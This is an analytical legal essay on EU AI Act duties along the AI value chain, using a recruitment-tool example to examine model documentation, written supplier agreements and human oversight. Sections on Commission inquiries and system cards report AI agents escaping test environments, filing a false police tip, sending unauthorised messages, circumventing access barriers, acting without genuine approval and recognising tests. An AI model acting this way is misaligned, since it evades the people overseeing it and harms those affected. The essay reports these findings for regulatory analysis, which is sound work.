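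| What happens | Provider of the high-risk system | What the original supplier owes |
|---|---|---|
| The software company builds its ranking tool on the AI developer's model | Software company | Model documentation and a written agreement |
| The employer puts its own name on the tool | Employer, though a contract may allocate the duties differently | Cooperation from the software company |
| The employer makes a substantial modification to the tool | Employer | Cooperation from the software company |
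| The employer ranks applicants with a chat assistant that was not high-risk | Employer | Cooperation from the assistant's maker, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk use |
| The assistant's maker advertises it for ranking applicants | The assistant's maker | Not applicable |

### The written agreement with the model provider

The list of required help covers companies that take over an existing AI system. The software company in the example bought a model and built the system itself, so it has to rely on Article 25(4). That paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system and its supplier to specify, in a written agreement, "the necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" so that the provider can fully comply with the Act.

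Until July 2026 the paragraph listed suppliers of AI systems, tools, services, components and processes, but not suppliers of models. Lawyers could still argue that it covered model providers. The think tank CERRE did so in June 2026 in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, which treats models as a kind of component. The wording supported this reading, because the paragraph exempted free and open-source suppliers "other than general-purpose AI models", an exception that would have had no purpose if models had been outside the paragraph.

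The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) settled the point by adding "AI model" to the list, so a model provider can no longer argue that the paragraph does not apply to it.

How much help the model provider must give is less clear. The paragraph requires the parties to *specify* the necessary help, but a model provider could offer an agreement that specifies almost nothing. Recital 88, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, is stronger because under it, suppliers should *provide* this help by written agreement. Recitals guide courts but create no duties. Still, an agreement that leaves the software company unable to comply does not serve the paragraph's stated aim, so a court would probably read the paragraph to require more than a signed agreement.

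The help must also reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art". That phrase surely refers to what engineers know how to do, and they have known how to return a token's probability for years. On this reading, returning token probabilities would remain part of the state of the art even if every provider stopped, as some have, and argued that withholding them was now normal. The harder cases concern things that only some providers can do, such as reading a well-calibrated estimate from the model's internal activity.

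If asked for full reasoning traces, a model provider would probably cite trade secrets. Article 25(5) protects these, but refers only to paragraphs 2 and 3. Since paragraph 3 does not require anyone to hand over information, the reference may well be a drafting error, and Recital 88 also protects suppliers' secrets. The software company would do better to ask for things that reveal little about how the model works, such as notice before the model is replaced, early access to the new version for testing, a promise not to redirect calls automatically, the probability behind each yes/no answer, and a list of known failures.

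Whether it gets them depends on its bargaining power. A large developer is unlikely to negotiate with every small customer, and will probably present its standard terms as the written agreement. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may recommend voluntary model terms. The sentence that allows this still mentions tools, services, components and processes but not models, because the European Parliament and Council rewrote the first part of the paragraph and left the second unchanged. The omission does not matter much on CERRE's reading of "components", and a strong supplier can ignore voluntary terms anyway.

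Article 25(4) is hard to apply to models with published weights. Its exemption for open-source suppliers excludes general-purpose models, so a developer that lets anyone download its model apparently needs a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on it, though it may not know who they are. Perhaps the model's licence and public documentation could serve as the agreement. In 2025, Meyers and colleagues asked the AI Office to clarify suppliers' obligations so that the duty does not discourage companies from supplying important inputs.

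Buying a model through a cloud platform causes a related problem. The software company's contract may then be with the platform, which did not train the model and can pass on only what the developer gives it. The platform and the developer are both arguably suppliers. A careful software company would check that the platform's contract with the developer lets the platform obtain the missing information.

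Article 25 is among the postponed high-risk rules, so for now the software company has to get these terms through ordinary negotiation. The Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Article 25, but they do not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Companies now choosing models for tools they will sell in 2028 therefore have no official interpretation of "specify" or "state of the art".

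It is also unclear what happens to a supplier that refuses to cooperate. The Act's original list of breaches that carry fines included the duties of providers and deployers but left out Article 25. In April 2026, two months before Parliament adopted its final position on the Omnibus, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to make breaches of that article punishable too. A software company would need such a sanction more than a better-worded right, because it is unlikely to want to sue a developer it depends on.

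### When does fine-tuning create a new model provider?

If the software company trains the model further on 10,000 old applications, its responsibility for the tool doesn't change, but the company could become a model provider, with its own duties under Chapter V.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations when the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ when it is not.

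Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near this. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. If the model has 100 billion parameters and each application has 2,000 tokens, three passes through 10,000 applications take

6 × 10¹¹ × 10,000 × 2,000 × 3 = 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations

The lower of the two fixed thresholds is about 3.3 × 10²², more than 900 times as much, and the higher is over 90,000 times as much. The Commission accepted in 2025 that few modifications at that time would cross a threshold.

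The rule is easy to apply, but the amount of computation is a poor measure of what matters to an overseer. A small amount of training on recruiters' thumbs-up clicks could make a model agree with its users more and express less doubt. Under the guidelines, the original developer's documentation would still count as the model's documentation, although the model in the tool would behave differently from the one described. The software company would have to describe the change in its system's technical documentation and test the modified model in that system.

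Teichmann suggests that the threshold could depend on how much the model's behaviour has changed, or on whether the new use is high-risk. Meyers and colleagues also doubt that computation is a good measure of risk in general, since developers can now obtain strong models with much less of it. Changed behaviour is the better test in principle, but a small company would have to measure it before knowing which rules applied. A recruitment tool already has to meet the high-risk requirements, so a looser threshold would mainly add paperwork in that case.

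A company that modifies a model enough to become its provider has to document only its changes, and can otherwise rely on the original documentation. Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes its model from the EU market but a downstream company builds it into a system and sells that system in the EU, the downstream company counts as the provider of both the model and the system.

### Complaints and the Commission's powers

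A software company that does not receive the model documentation can complain to the AI Office under Article 89, which gives downstream providers this right. The complaint must state the facts, the provisions concerned, and why the company thinks the model provider has broken them. Complaining costs far less than a lawsuit, but the company gets no compensation and cannot force the AI Office to act quickly.

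The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set covered security, independent testing and post-release monitoring. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor taken part in informal talks.

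If the answers to such a request are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments for this. It can also demand measures to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict a model or require the provider to withdraw or recall it. According to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

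These powers suit a complaint about missing documentation better than one about a missing contract term. The Commission's requests to model providers check compliance with Articles 53 and 55, on documentation and systemic risk, while the written agreement comes under the chapter on high-risk systems. An official could reasonably be unsure whether the AI Office or a national authority should pursue a model provider that refuses to sign one.

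National authorities supervise the recruitment tool. If an authority cannot obtain the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. This access may be the software company's best protection, since an investigator could then see that a fault came from the model. The company would still have to correct the tool.

The supervisor changes if the model's developer sells its own recruitment tool. Under the amended Act, the AI Office alone supervises systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's provider, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. Recruitment is not among the exceptions. The AI Office, which has direct access to the model's developer, could therefore supervise one recruitment tool while a national authority without that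 access supervises a nearly identical one.

### Questions about models that are harder to monitor

On 6 November 2026 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told reporters that she wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. The companies had reported incidents, but the Commission did not have complete information. She added that it had sometimes learned of cases from the press, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports.

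The Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to reporting by the news outlet Rapporteur cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It was presumably referring to the shorter and less informative reasoning traces that researchers have found in recent models.

By 4 December the Commission was preparing to go further. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The companies may argue that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research and they were testing their models when the agents escaped. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still amount to a failure to assess risks during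 internal research.

Any result would help the recruiter only indirectly, because the Commission is asking about systemic risk, specifically whether a developer can keep its most capable models under control. A developer could satisfy the Commission by monitoring full traces internally while sending customers short summaries. But if the Commission found that a developer had made its models too hard to monitor and demanded a change, every company that builds on them might benefit, including those without the money or influence to ask for it.

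### Who compensates the people who are harmed?

Fines go to the state, but people who are harmed can seek compensation under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, whether customers download it or use it over the internet. People seeking compensation have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

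Under the Product Liability Directive, the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the product if the component was built in under the product maker's control and made the product defective. The directive does not single out AI models, but a model sold as an online service is hard to distinguish from other software, which the directive covers. agentliability-eu's anonymous *EU AI Act Article 25 Value Chain Responsibilities Guide* rightly notes that this liability applies alongside Article 25. The original developer of a defective system may therefore have to pay damages even where another company has become the provider under the AI Act.

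Suppose a company builds a medical device on a language model, and the device recommends a wrong dose. The injured patient could sue the device's maker and, if the model was defective, the model's developer too. The developer would have a defence if the fault came from the device's design or from instructions the maker gave the developer. It would probably argue that the maker should have had a doctor check the dose. Much of the case could then depend on who was responsible for designing the oversight.

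Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a company fails to do so. They can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. A developer may therefore find it harder to defend itself if its model leaves almost no trace of its reasoning.

None of this helps much if the recruitment tool wrongly rejects someone. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not create liability on their own. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

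The rejected applicant would usually bring her claim against the employer, under national anti-discrimination law. Under the AI Act, she can complain to the national authority, and the employer must explain the main reasons for the decision and the tool's role in it. The employer can try to recover its losses from the software company, and the software company from the AI developer, as far as their contracts allow. Standard terms usually limit such claims, so the software company may well end up paying for the model's error.

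### How should the duties be divided?

Teichmann argues that companies that design and train models should have duties of transparency and safety, and that companies that adapt or use them should manage the risks of a particular use. He divides responsibility according to who has control, who can foresee a harm, who benefits and who can prevent it. On these criteria, there is a case for asking more of model providers than the Act now does. If 500 software companies build on a model trained in a way that makes it sound certain even when its answers are unreliable, each has to discover and work around the same flaw. The developer could reduce the flaw once for all of them, and only the developer has access to the training.

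Some of those who favour stricter rules worry more about enforcement than about the text. Uuk reports that The Future Society and other groups wrote to EU leaders in November that the most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check these claims, including those about evaluation results. Such checks would also help a software company that relies on a developer's published calibration figures.

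Model providers can reply that they cannot foresee every use of a model that goes into thousands of products. They cannot know, for example, that "shift lead, yard" is a planning job at one local employer, or how a recruiter in Poznań will read a score. If they had to answer for each product, they would probably forbid high-risk uses, and software companies might then turn to weaker models or hide what they were building.

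This is a good argument against making developers responsible for the recruiter's screen, but a much weaker one against duties that matter in almost any use. A developer who knows nothing about warehouse jobs can still foresee that customers will want to know when the model is unsure, test a new version before it replaces the old one, and hear about serious faults that others have found. Teichmann likewise thinks that developers can foresee the general risks of their models, though not each particular harm.

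Meyers and colleagues argue for "value-chain neutrality", meaning that the law should not favour one way of dividing the work between companies without a strong reason, such as accountability. The applicant faces the same risks whether the recruitment tool comes from the AI developer itself, a software company that uses a hosted model, or one that runs downloaded weights.

They accept that it can be useful to give one company the main responsibility before a product goes on the market, to avoid duplicated work. Once it is on the market, they want every company in the chain to share the information that others need to meet their duties and deal with incidents. The Act falls short of this because developers of models without systemic risk have no duty to monitor them after release, and the Act does not require these developers and their downstream customers to tell each other about serious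 incidents.

Suppose the software company finds that the model consistently marks down people with career breaks, and 40 other companies use the same model to rank applicants. The software company must correct its own tool and may have to report the problem to the authorities. But if the model carries no systemic risk, neither the software company nor the developer has to warn the other 40. A written agreement between the two could require a warning, but only if they thought of it in advance. A duty to pass on reports of such problems would add little work for developers and wouldn't require them to foresee how anyone will use the model.

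Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that progress in AI capabilities must not come at the expense of the ability to scrutinise the systems, because AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. They start from the incidents of 2026, including one in which Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. Their point applies however the duties are divided. If a developer cannot tell why its model did something, a contract cannot make it share the reason, and a court or regulator will struggle to decide who was at fault.

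A legal requirement that models stay open to scrutiny would be most useful for agents, such as one that writes to applicants, because investigators may need to find out why an agent ignored an instruction. The requirement could make models somewhat less capable if it ruled out efficient designs. Lawmakers would also have to decide how much visibility is enough. They may get a first idea of what developers can measure from the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

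## What must model providers tell downstream providers?

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required model providers to give information about their models to the companies that build on them. The software company therefore has a source of information besides its contract about the model inside its recruitment tool. How much this helps an overseer depends mostly on whether a provider can meet the duty with a fixed list of facts or must also explain where its model goes wrong.

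### The general duty and the minimum list

According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a model provider has to prepare two sets of documents. The first is technical documentation that the AI Office and national authorities can request. It covers how the provider trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The second is for "providers of AI systems who intend to integrate" the model. It must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, enable them to comply with their own duties under the Act, and contain at least the elements in Annex XII. Because this includes providers who only intend to integrate the model, a software company can ask for the information while it is still comparing models.

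The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists eleven elements. Eight describe the model in general terms: its intended tasks and the kinds of system it can go into, its acceptable use policy, its release date and methods of distribution, how it interacts with outside hardware or software, the versions of relevant software, its architecture and number of parameters, the type and format of its inputs and outputs, and its licence. The other three are the technical means needed to integrate the model, the maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the type, origin and curation of the data used for training, testing and validation.

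Some of these facts matter for oversight, including the maximum input size. The 300 applications for the planner job, at 800 words each, come to 240,000 words, or roughly 320,000 tokens. If the model accepts at most 200,000 tokens, it cannot compare all the applicants in one request. The software company then has to score them separately or in batches, and the recruiter should know that a score of 72 does not come from a comparison with the whole pool. But the maximum input size does not show how reliably the model reads a CV in the middle of a very long text.

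Annex XII does not require information about error rates, languages the model handles badly, or how reliable its answers are, so a provider could supply all eleven elements without mentioning a weakness. The word "limitations" appears only in the general duty.

### What signatories of the Code have promised

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into more specific commitments. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance. Providers that do not sign must show compliance by other adequate means.

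In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation (Euronews, 2025), but Article 53 still applies to it.

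The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers documentation. Signatories commit to documenting a model when they place it on the market and updating the documents when relevant facts change. They also commit to keeping earlier versions until ten years after the model's release, but they promise customers only the most recent version. If a rejected applicant complains in 2029 about a decision made in 2028, the software company may need to show what it knew about the model at the time, so it should save its own copies.

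Signatories have also promised to give downstream providers, on request, any further information they need to comply with the Act or to understand the model capabilities and limitations that matter for their own systems. They must do so within a reasonable time, and within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. This is the chapter's most useful promise for the software company because it isn't limited to a set list of information.

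An answer within two weeks is fast enough for a company that is still choosing a model, but slow when a provider replaces one. If the provider gives two weeks' notice, as with Gemini 4 Argon, an answer about the new model could arrive on the day of the switch.

Customers may also have to request the basic documents. On its help page *EU AI Act*, OpenAI directs customers who want model documentation to a contact form. The Code provides for such requests, although the introduction to its documentation template states that model providers should proactively give downstream providers the information intended for them.

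### Trade secrets and open models

Article 53 and the Code both protect trade secrets and confidential business information, so a provider can refuse some requests. It has a much better reason to withhold a description of its training methods than a table showing how often the model's yes/no answers are right at each level of confidence, because the table reveals very little about how to build the model.

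Recipients of the documentation have to respect its confidentiality, which could limit what they can tell deployers. Suppose the model provider discloses in confidence that the model reads Polish less accurately than English. The software company has to describe the tool's limitations in the instructions for use, but it may not be free to repeat what it learned. It can instead test the tool on Polish CVs and give the employer its own results, which would be more useful to the recruiter than the model provider's disclosure.

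Some open models are exempt from the documentation duties. To qualify, a model must have a free and open-source licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it, and the provider must publish its weights and information on its architecture and how to use it. Models with systemic risk are not exempt. A model whose weights anyone can download but whose licence forbids certain uses would probably not qualify either.

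As a result, the company with the most access to a model may have the weakest right to information about it from the developer. If the software company downloads an exempt model, it can read every reasoning trace and token probability, but Article 53 gives it no right to ask the developer about known faults. It may have to rely on the written agreement under Article 25(4).

### The Form, field by field

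The Code includes a template, the *Model Documentation Form*, which signatories may use to record everything the chapter requires. Crosses beside each field show whether the information goes to the AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers, or more than one of them.

Downstream providers receive the model's name and versions, its release dates, and the names of any earlier models it was adapted from. They also receive the types and maximum sizes of inputs and outputs, the distribution channels, the kind of licence, the acceptable use policy, and the model's hardware and software requirements. They learn whether the data came from sources such as web crawling, users or other companies, and how the model provider cleaned and processed it. The recommended lengths of the written answers add up to only about 1,100 words.

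The field on architecture has a recommended length of 20 words and gives "a transformer architecture" as an example. That answer fits nearly every current language model and would not tell the software company whether the model reuses its layers. A provider could include that detail in 12 words, as in "a transformer that runs some layers twice before it writes each token".

Annex XII calls for the number of parameters, but the Form gives downstream providers only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. The AI Office gets the number to at least two significant figures. The less precise figure does not disadvantage a recruiter, but it shows that the Form sometimes gives downstream providers less than the annex's wording suggests.

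In the field on intended uses, a provider can list either the uses it intends or those it restricts. It has the same choice in the field on suitable types of system. A provider could therefore write "decision support systems", one of the Form's own examples, and leave the software company to work out whether that includes decisions about jobs.

The more revealing fields go only to authorities, and their recommended lengths total about 1,900 words. They cover the model's design specifications, the training process, the reasons for the main design choices, the scope of the data, and any steps the provider took to find bias in it. The sample answer for the training field describes a developer post-training its model on human preferences. The software company would particularly like to know whether a developer did this, because training on human approval risks making a model overconfident and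 sycophantic. The field on scope covers the languages and regions in the data, which could help explain why the tool scores Polish CVs less reliably.

The table compares the Form with the five abilities that overseers must have under Article 14(4).

| Ability in Article 14(4) | What the software company needs to know about the model | Fields it receives | Fields only authorities can request |
|---|---|---|---|
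| (a) Understand capacities and limitations, and notice anomalies | Where the model does worse, for example on CVs in Polish | Intended uses, suitable types of system, input limits | Languages and regions in the data, steps against bias |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Whether the model sounds certain when wrong or tends to agree with users | None | Training process |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | How well confidence matches accuracy, and what reasoning traces leave out | Output format | Training process, reasons for design choices |
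| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | Whether the model takes corrections into account | None | None |
| (e) Intervene or interrupt | Whether the model stops when told to | Means of integration, in part | None |

No field in the Form, for any recipient, covers evaluation results, calibration, the faithfulness of reasoning traces or the model's response to interruption. A provider could include this information under another heading, such as the means of integration, but nothing in the Form prompts it to.

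The gaps for points (d) and (e) matter less than they appear to in the table, because the software company's own program can hold back letters and end a run. But the company can fill the gaps for (b) and (c) only by testing.

An authority investigating the recruitment tool can ask the AI Office for the parts of the Form it strictly needs. The Code expressly mentions high-risk systems built on another company's model as a reason for such a request. The authority might then learn that the developer trained the model on human approval, even though the company under investigation has never received that information.

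### Does the list settle the matter?

A model provider has some arguments for telling customers only what Annex XII lists. The European Commission's *Recital 101* page describes the purpose of the rules as "proportionate transparency measures", and a provider with thousands of customers cannot study each one's legal duties. The Commission can amend Annex XII as technology develops, which suggests that it should add new subjects there, rather than individual customers demanding them. Article 53 mentions evaluation results only in the paragraph on documentation for authorities, so lawmakers may have meant to keep them from customers.

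The wording of point (b) weighs against this reading. The information must enable a good understanding and compliance, *and* it must contain the elements in the annex "at a minimum". If the annex were enough, the first requirement would have no effect. The annex also does not cover limitations, so a provider that supplied only its eleven elements could not give anyone a good understanding of the model's limitations. Recital 101 calls the annexes the "minimal set of elements". The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that customers must be able to understand the model and fulfil their own obligations, and it does not mention the list.

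Signatories have an even weaker case for providing only the listed information, since they have promised to answer necessary questions that the Form leaves out. Filling in the Form also does not prove that they comply with the Act. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, a law firm's note, quotes the Code's statement that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

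The broad reading is therefore better, and it covers facts that an overseer needs. A model provider should not withhold what it knows about calibration just because Article 14 will not bind the software company until December 2027. The software company needs a good understanding of the model's limitations now, whichever of its own duties already apply.

It is less clear whether a model provider has to find out things it doesn't know. Making it test the model on warehouse CVs for one customer would be unreasonable. But a provider that had never checked whether the model's stated confidence is related to its accuracy would struggle to argue that it had explained the model's limitations.

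The narrow reading will probably prevail wherever nobody objects to it. The software company has to know what to ask, and a general question such as "What are the model's limitations?" is likely to get a link to a public report. If the company asks how often the model is right when its stated confidence is 90%, the provider has to supply a figure, admit that it has none, or give a reason for refusing. A refusal would give the company something specific to take to the AI Office.

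### What the latest system cards contain

Much of what is publicly known about how models behave comes from system cards, which developers publish on their own initiative or under other commitments. System cards are far longer than the Form and report many of the test results that the Form has no field for.

The card's section on GPT-6 Astra's data and general training is about 110 words long and mentions diverse datasets, filtering and reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason. Other sections contain more detail, some of which would matter to anyone who builds a recruitment agent. For example, OpenAI trains Astra to follow a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to pause for the user's approval, such as before it sends certain messages.

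OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Astra sent unauthorised messages to outsiders in 1.7% of cases without the policy and 1.4% with it. For its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 12.9% and 8.4%. The tests were deliberately difficult, so an ordinary recruitment agent should do better. Still, a software company using the older model would learn from these figures that the policy prevents only about a third of such messages. It would also learn that it has to include such a policy if it writes the agent's instructions itself.

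The card also includes results from AISI, which gave Astra difficult simulated hacking tasks. Astra asked the user for permission to take certain actions in 81% of cases. In 27%, it went ahead although it had received only automated messages, some of which it had recognised as automated. This result also matters for hiring, though the setting is very different. If the recruitment agent emails the recruiter for approval and gets an out-of-office reply, the software company cannot count on the model to wait, so its own program has to block the action until the recruiter approves.

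In another test, Astra tried to get round barriers such as "access denied" messages in 19% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI notes that most of these situations were low-stakes and that it had switched off safeguards that might have stopped the model.

The section on factual errors is less helpful to the recruiter. OpenAI took conversations in which users had reported a mistake, then measured how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the reported one. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor on both measures. Neither measure relates errors to the model's confidence, so the results don't show whether the recruiter could recognise the errors that remain. In the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged concealed uncertainty less often for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but coding is a different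 kind of work from recruitment.

System cards also change after release. By the end of September, OpenAI had listed six updates to Astra's card, one of which corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. If a company building a medical tool had copied the original figures into its documentation on 3 September, it would have had to notice the correction and replace them.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model, in November. Their card contains at least one explicit finding about calibration, from an exercise with teams of biology experts. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the model was very capable at reviewing literature and analysing data but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and to the relative importance of technical details. The model also overestimated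 how new a minor variation on existing work was. A downstream provider should hear about this kind of limitation, but the finding concerns research ideas and does not show how the model would judge an applicant's planning experience.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a feature of Fable 5.2 that is more directly relevant to the tool. When Fable blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers instead. If this fallback also applies to the software company's requests, a different model could occasionally score the CV of a former security tester than scores the other 299. Anthropic's early tests found about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, and ordinary CVs should rarely trigger one.

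Both companies also report that their models sometimes show awareness of being tested, which weakens the test results. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of cases, up from 2.8% for its predecessor. In tests by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, the share reached 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about whether Astra would behave well. According to Help Net Security, the Claude 5.2 models showed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

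Customers should therefore be cautious about figures on permissions and restrictions, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. The software company's trials with old applications can look exactly like the tool's normal work, so the model is less likely to recognise them as tests.

Public reports can also contain less than Annex XII requires. For the earlier Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the article *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, the architecture, and the training data and methods as undisclosed. Anthropic may well give customers the required items in confidence. A software company that has read only the public reports should request the documentation, because it is entitled to facts that the public doesn't get.

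### Transparency scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose about their main models, using 100 indicators that range from the sources of training data to how people use the model after release. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle group, which averaged 36. This edition was still the latest in October 2026, when Exame reported on it in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

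Some of the drop reflects stricter scoring, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and made several old ones harder to meet. But some companies did disclose less. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, published how much computation it used for training, but it no longer did so a year later.

The index is only a rough guide for the software company. It measures public disclosure, so a low score doesn't show that a developer has withheld documentation from its customers. Many indicators, such as those on energy use, also have nothing to do with human oversight. The findings on evaluations are more relevant. Developers publish many test results but often too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests, and none adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the test questions. If a model was trained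 on the test questions, its accuracy and calibration can look better than they will be on new CVs.

Companies that had signed the Code scored slightly higher than those that hadn't. Wan and colleagues attribute this mostly to the indicators on distribution and use, such as those on usage policies. The Form gives downstream providers the same kind of information. The researchers finalised the scores before October 2025, only weeks after Article 53 began to apply, so the difference is weak evidence of what the law has achieved. Signatories may already have been more open before they signed.

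Developers that publish their models' weights varied widely in how much else they disclosed. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. A company that chooses a downloadable model for its full reasoning traces could therefore still learn very little about how the developer trained it. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Their customers may ask more questions, or the companies may have less to lose by answering than the developers of the most capable models. Either way, IBM's score suggests that trade secrets don't rule out much fuller disclosure.

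## What should a model's documentation say about oversight?

The Form for model providers has no field for calibration, what a reasoning trace leaves out, or how a model responds to a stop request. A company that puts a new recruitment tool on the market from December 2027 must explain in writing how people can oversee it. The company needs some of the missing information to do that properly, but it can find out only part of it by itself.

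### What the software company must write

Under Article 11, the software company has to prepare technical documentation for the authorities before it sells the tool, and keep it up to date. Annex IV requires this documentation to include an assessment of the oversight measures needed under Article 14, including the technical measures that help employers interpret the output. It must also describe in detail the tool's accuracy, overall and for particular groups of people, and its foreseeable unintended outcomes. The company must name the outside models it used, describe any changes it planned in advance, and include test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form.

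If the company writes that recruiters can override any score, it has described a measure but not assessed it. To assess it, the company would have to find out whether recruiters override incorrect scores and leave correct ones alone.

Article 13 requires the instructions for use, which are for the employer, to be concise, complete, correct and clear. They must cover the tool's accuracy and what could lower it, the information employers need to interpret the output, the oversight measures, and maintenance, including software updates. Where appropriate, they must also state how well the tool works for particular groups. It is hard to be both concise and complete, and a recruiter will not read 60 pages, so the same fact has to appear in two forms. An authority needs to see how the company tested the tool's confidence, and the recruiter needs to know which judgments to check.

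### What only the model provider knows

The software company can test how often the tool misjudges a CV, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and whether it defers to a recruiter's opinion. But only the model's developer knows whether it rewarded answers that human raters liked, whether it scored the reasoning traces during training, and whether it trained the model on texts from a published benchmark.

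The developer also controls what happens on its own servers. The software company depends on the developer to tell it whether a second model answers when a filter blocks a request, whether a web search continues after the recruiter presses stop, and when a new version will arrive. The developer may know of faults that other customers have reported but the software company has not yet run into.

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) studied this dependence with software and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They considered a tool that uses another company's language model, without further training, to read CVs, score applicants and produce a shortlist. They argue that access to the fuller information reserved for authorities would help downstream providers meet their duties. They also want model providers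 to state clearly whether and under what conditions their model suits a high-risk use.

The second request seems more useful than the first. If the software company learns that the developer trained the model on human approval, it has a reason to test for overconfidence. But the developer may have corrected the problem later, and only a test can show whether it remains. A clear statement of the conditions would help the company straight away, if it went beyond a general warning to keep a human involved.

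### What official guidance and standards offer

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to Article 14, developed during a pilot scheme with companies. Its most useful idea is a "forced error" mode, which the provider builds into the system to produce some deliberately wrong outputs so that the employer can see which ones its staff catch. The mode should work only in a test environment, so that planted errors don't harm real applicants. This is the planted-error trial suggested earlier for the software company, except that each employer could repeat it with its own recruiters.

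AESIA also recommends that a person validate each action in high-risk uses, even when there are many, and advises against relying on corrections afterwards. The system should record what it proposed and what the person finally did. With these records, an employer could see that a recruiter had changed none of the system's proposals for 300 applications.

The guide fits language models less well. It states that people must be able to interpret a system's "reasoning mechanisms", which nobody can fully do for a current language model. It recommends counterfactuals, which show how a different fact would have changed the result. The software company can produce these with the method it uses for its paired tests. The guide does not discuss general-purpose models, so it does not cover what to ask their providers.

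Punzi and colleagues turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a checklist for recruitment tools, with 94 items and 488 questions. Some questions address problems a company could easily miss. One asks how recruiters learn that two applicants' scores do not differ significantly, since a ranking always puts 71 above 70. Others ask what happens to already processed applications when someone stops the system, and how the company reassesses oversight when the model or the screen changes.

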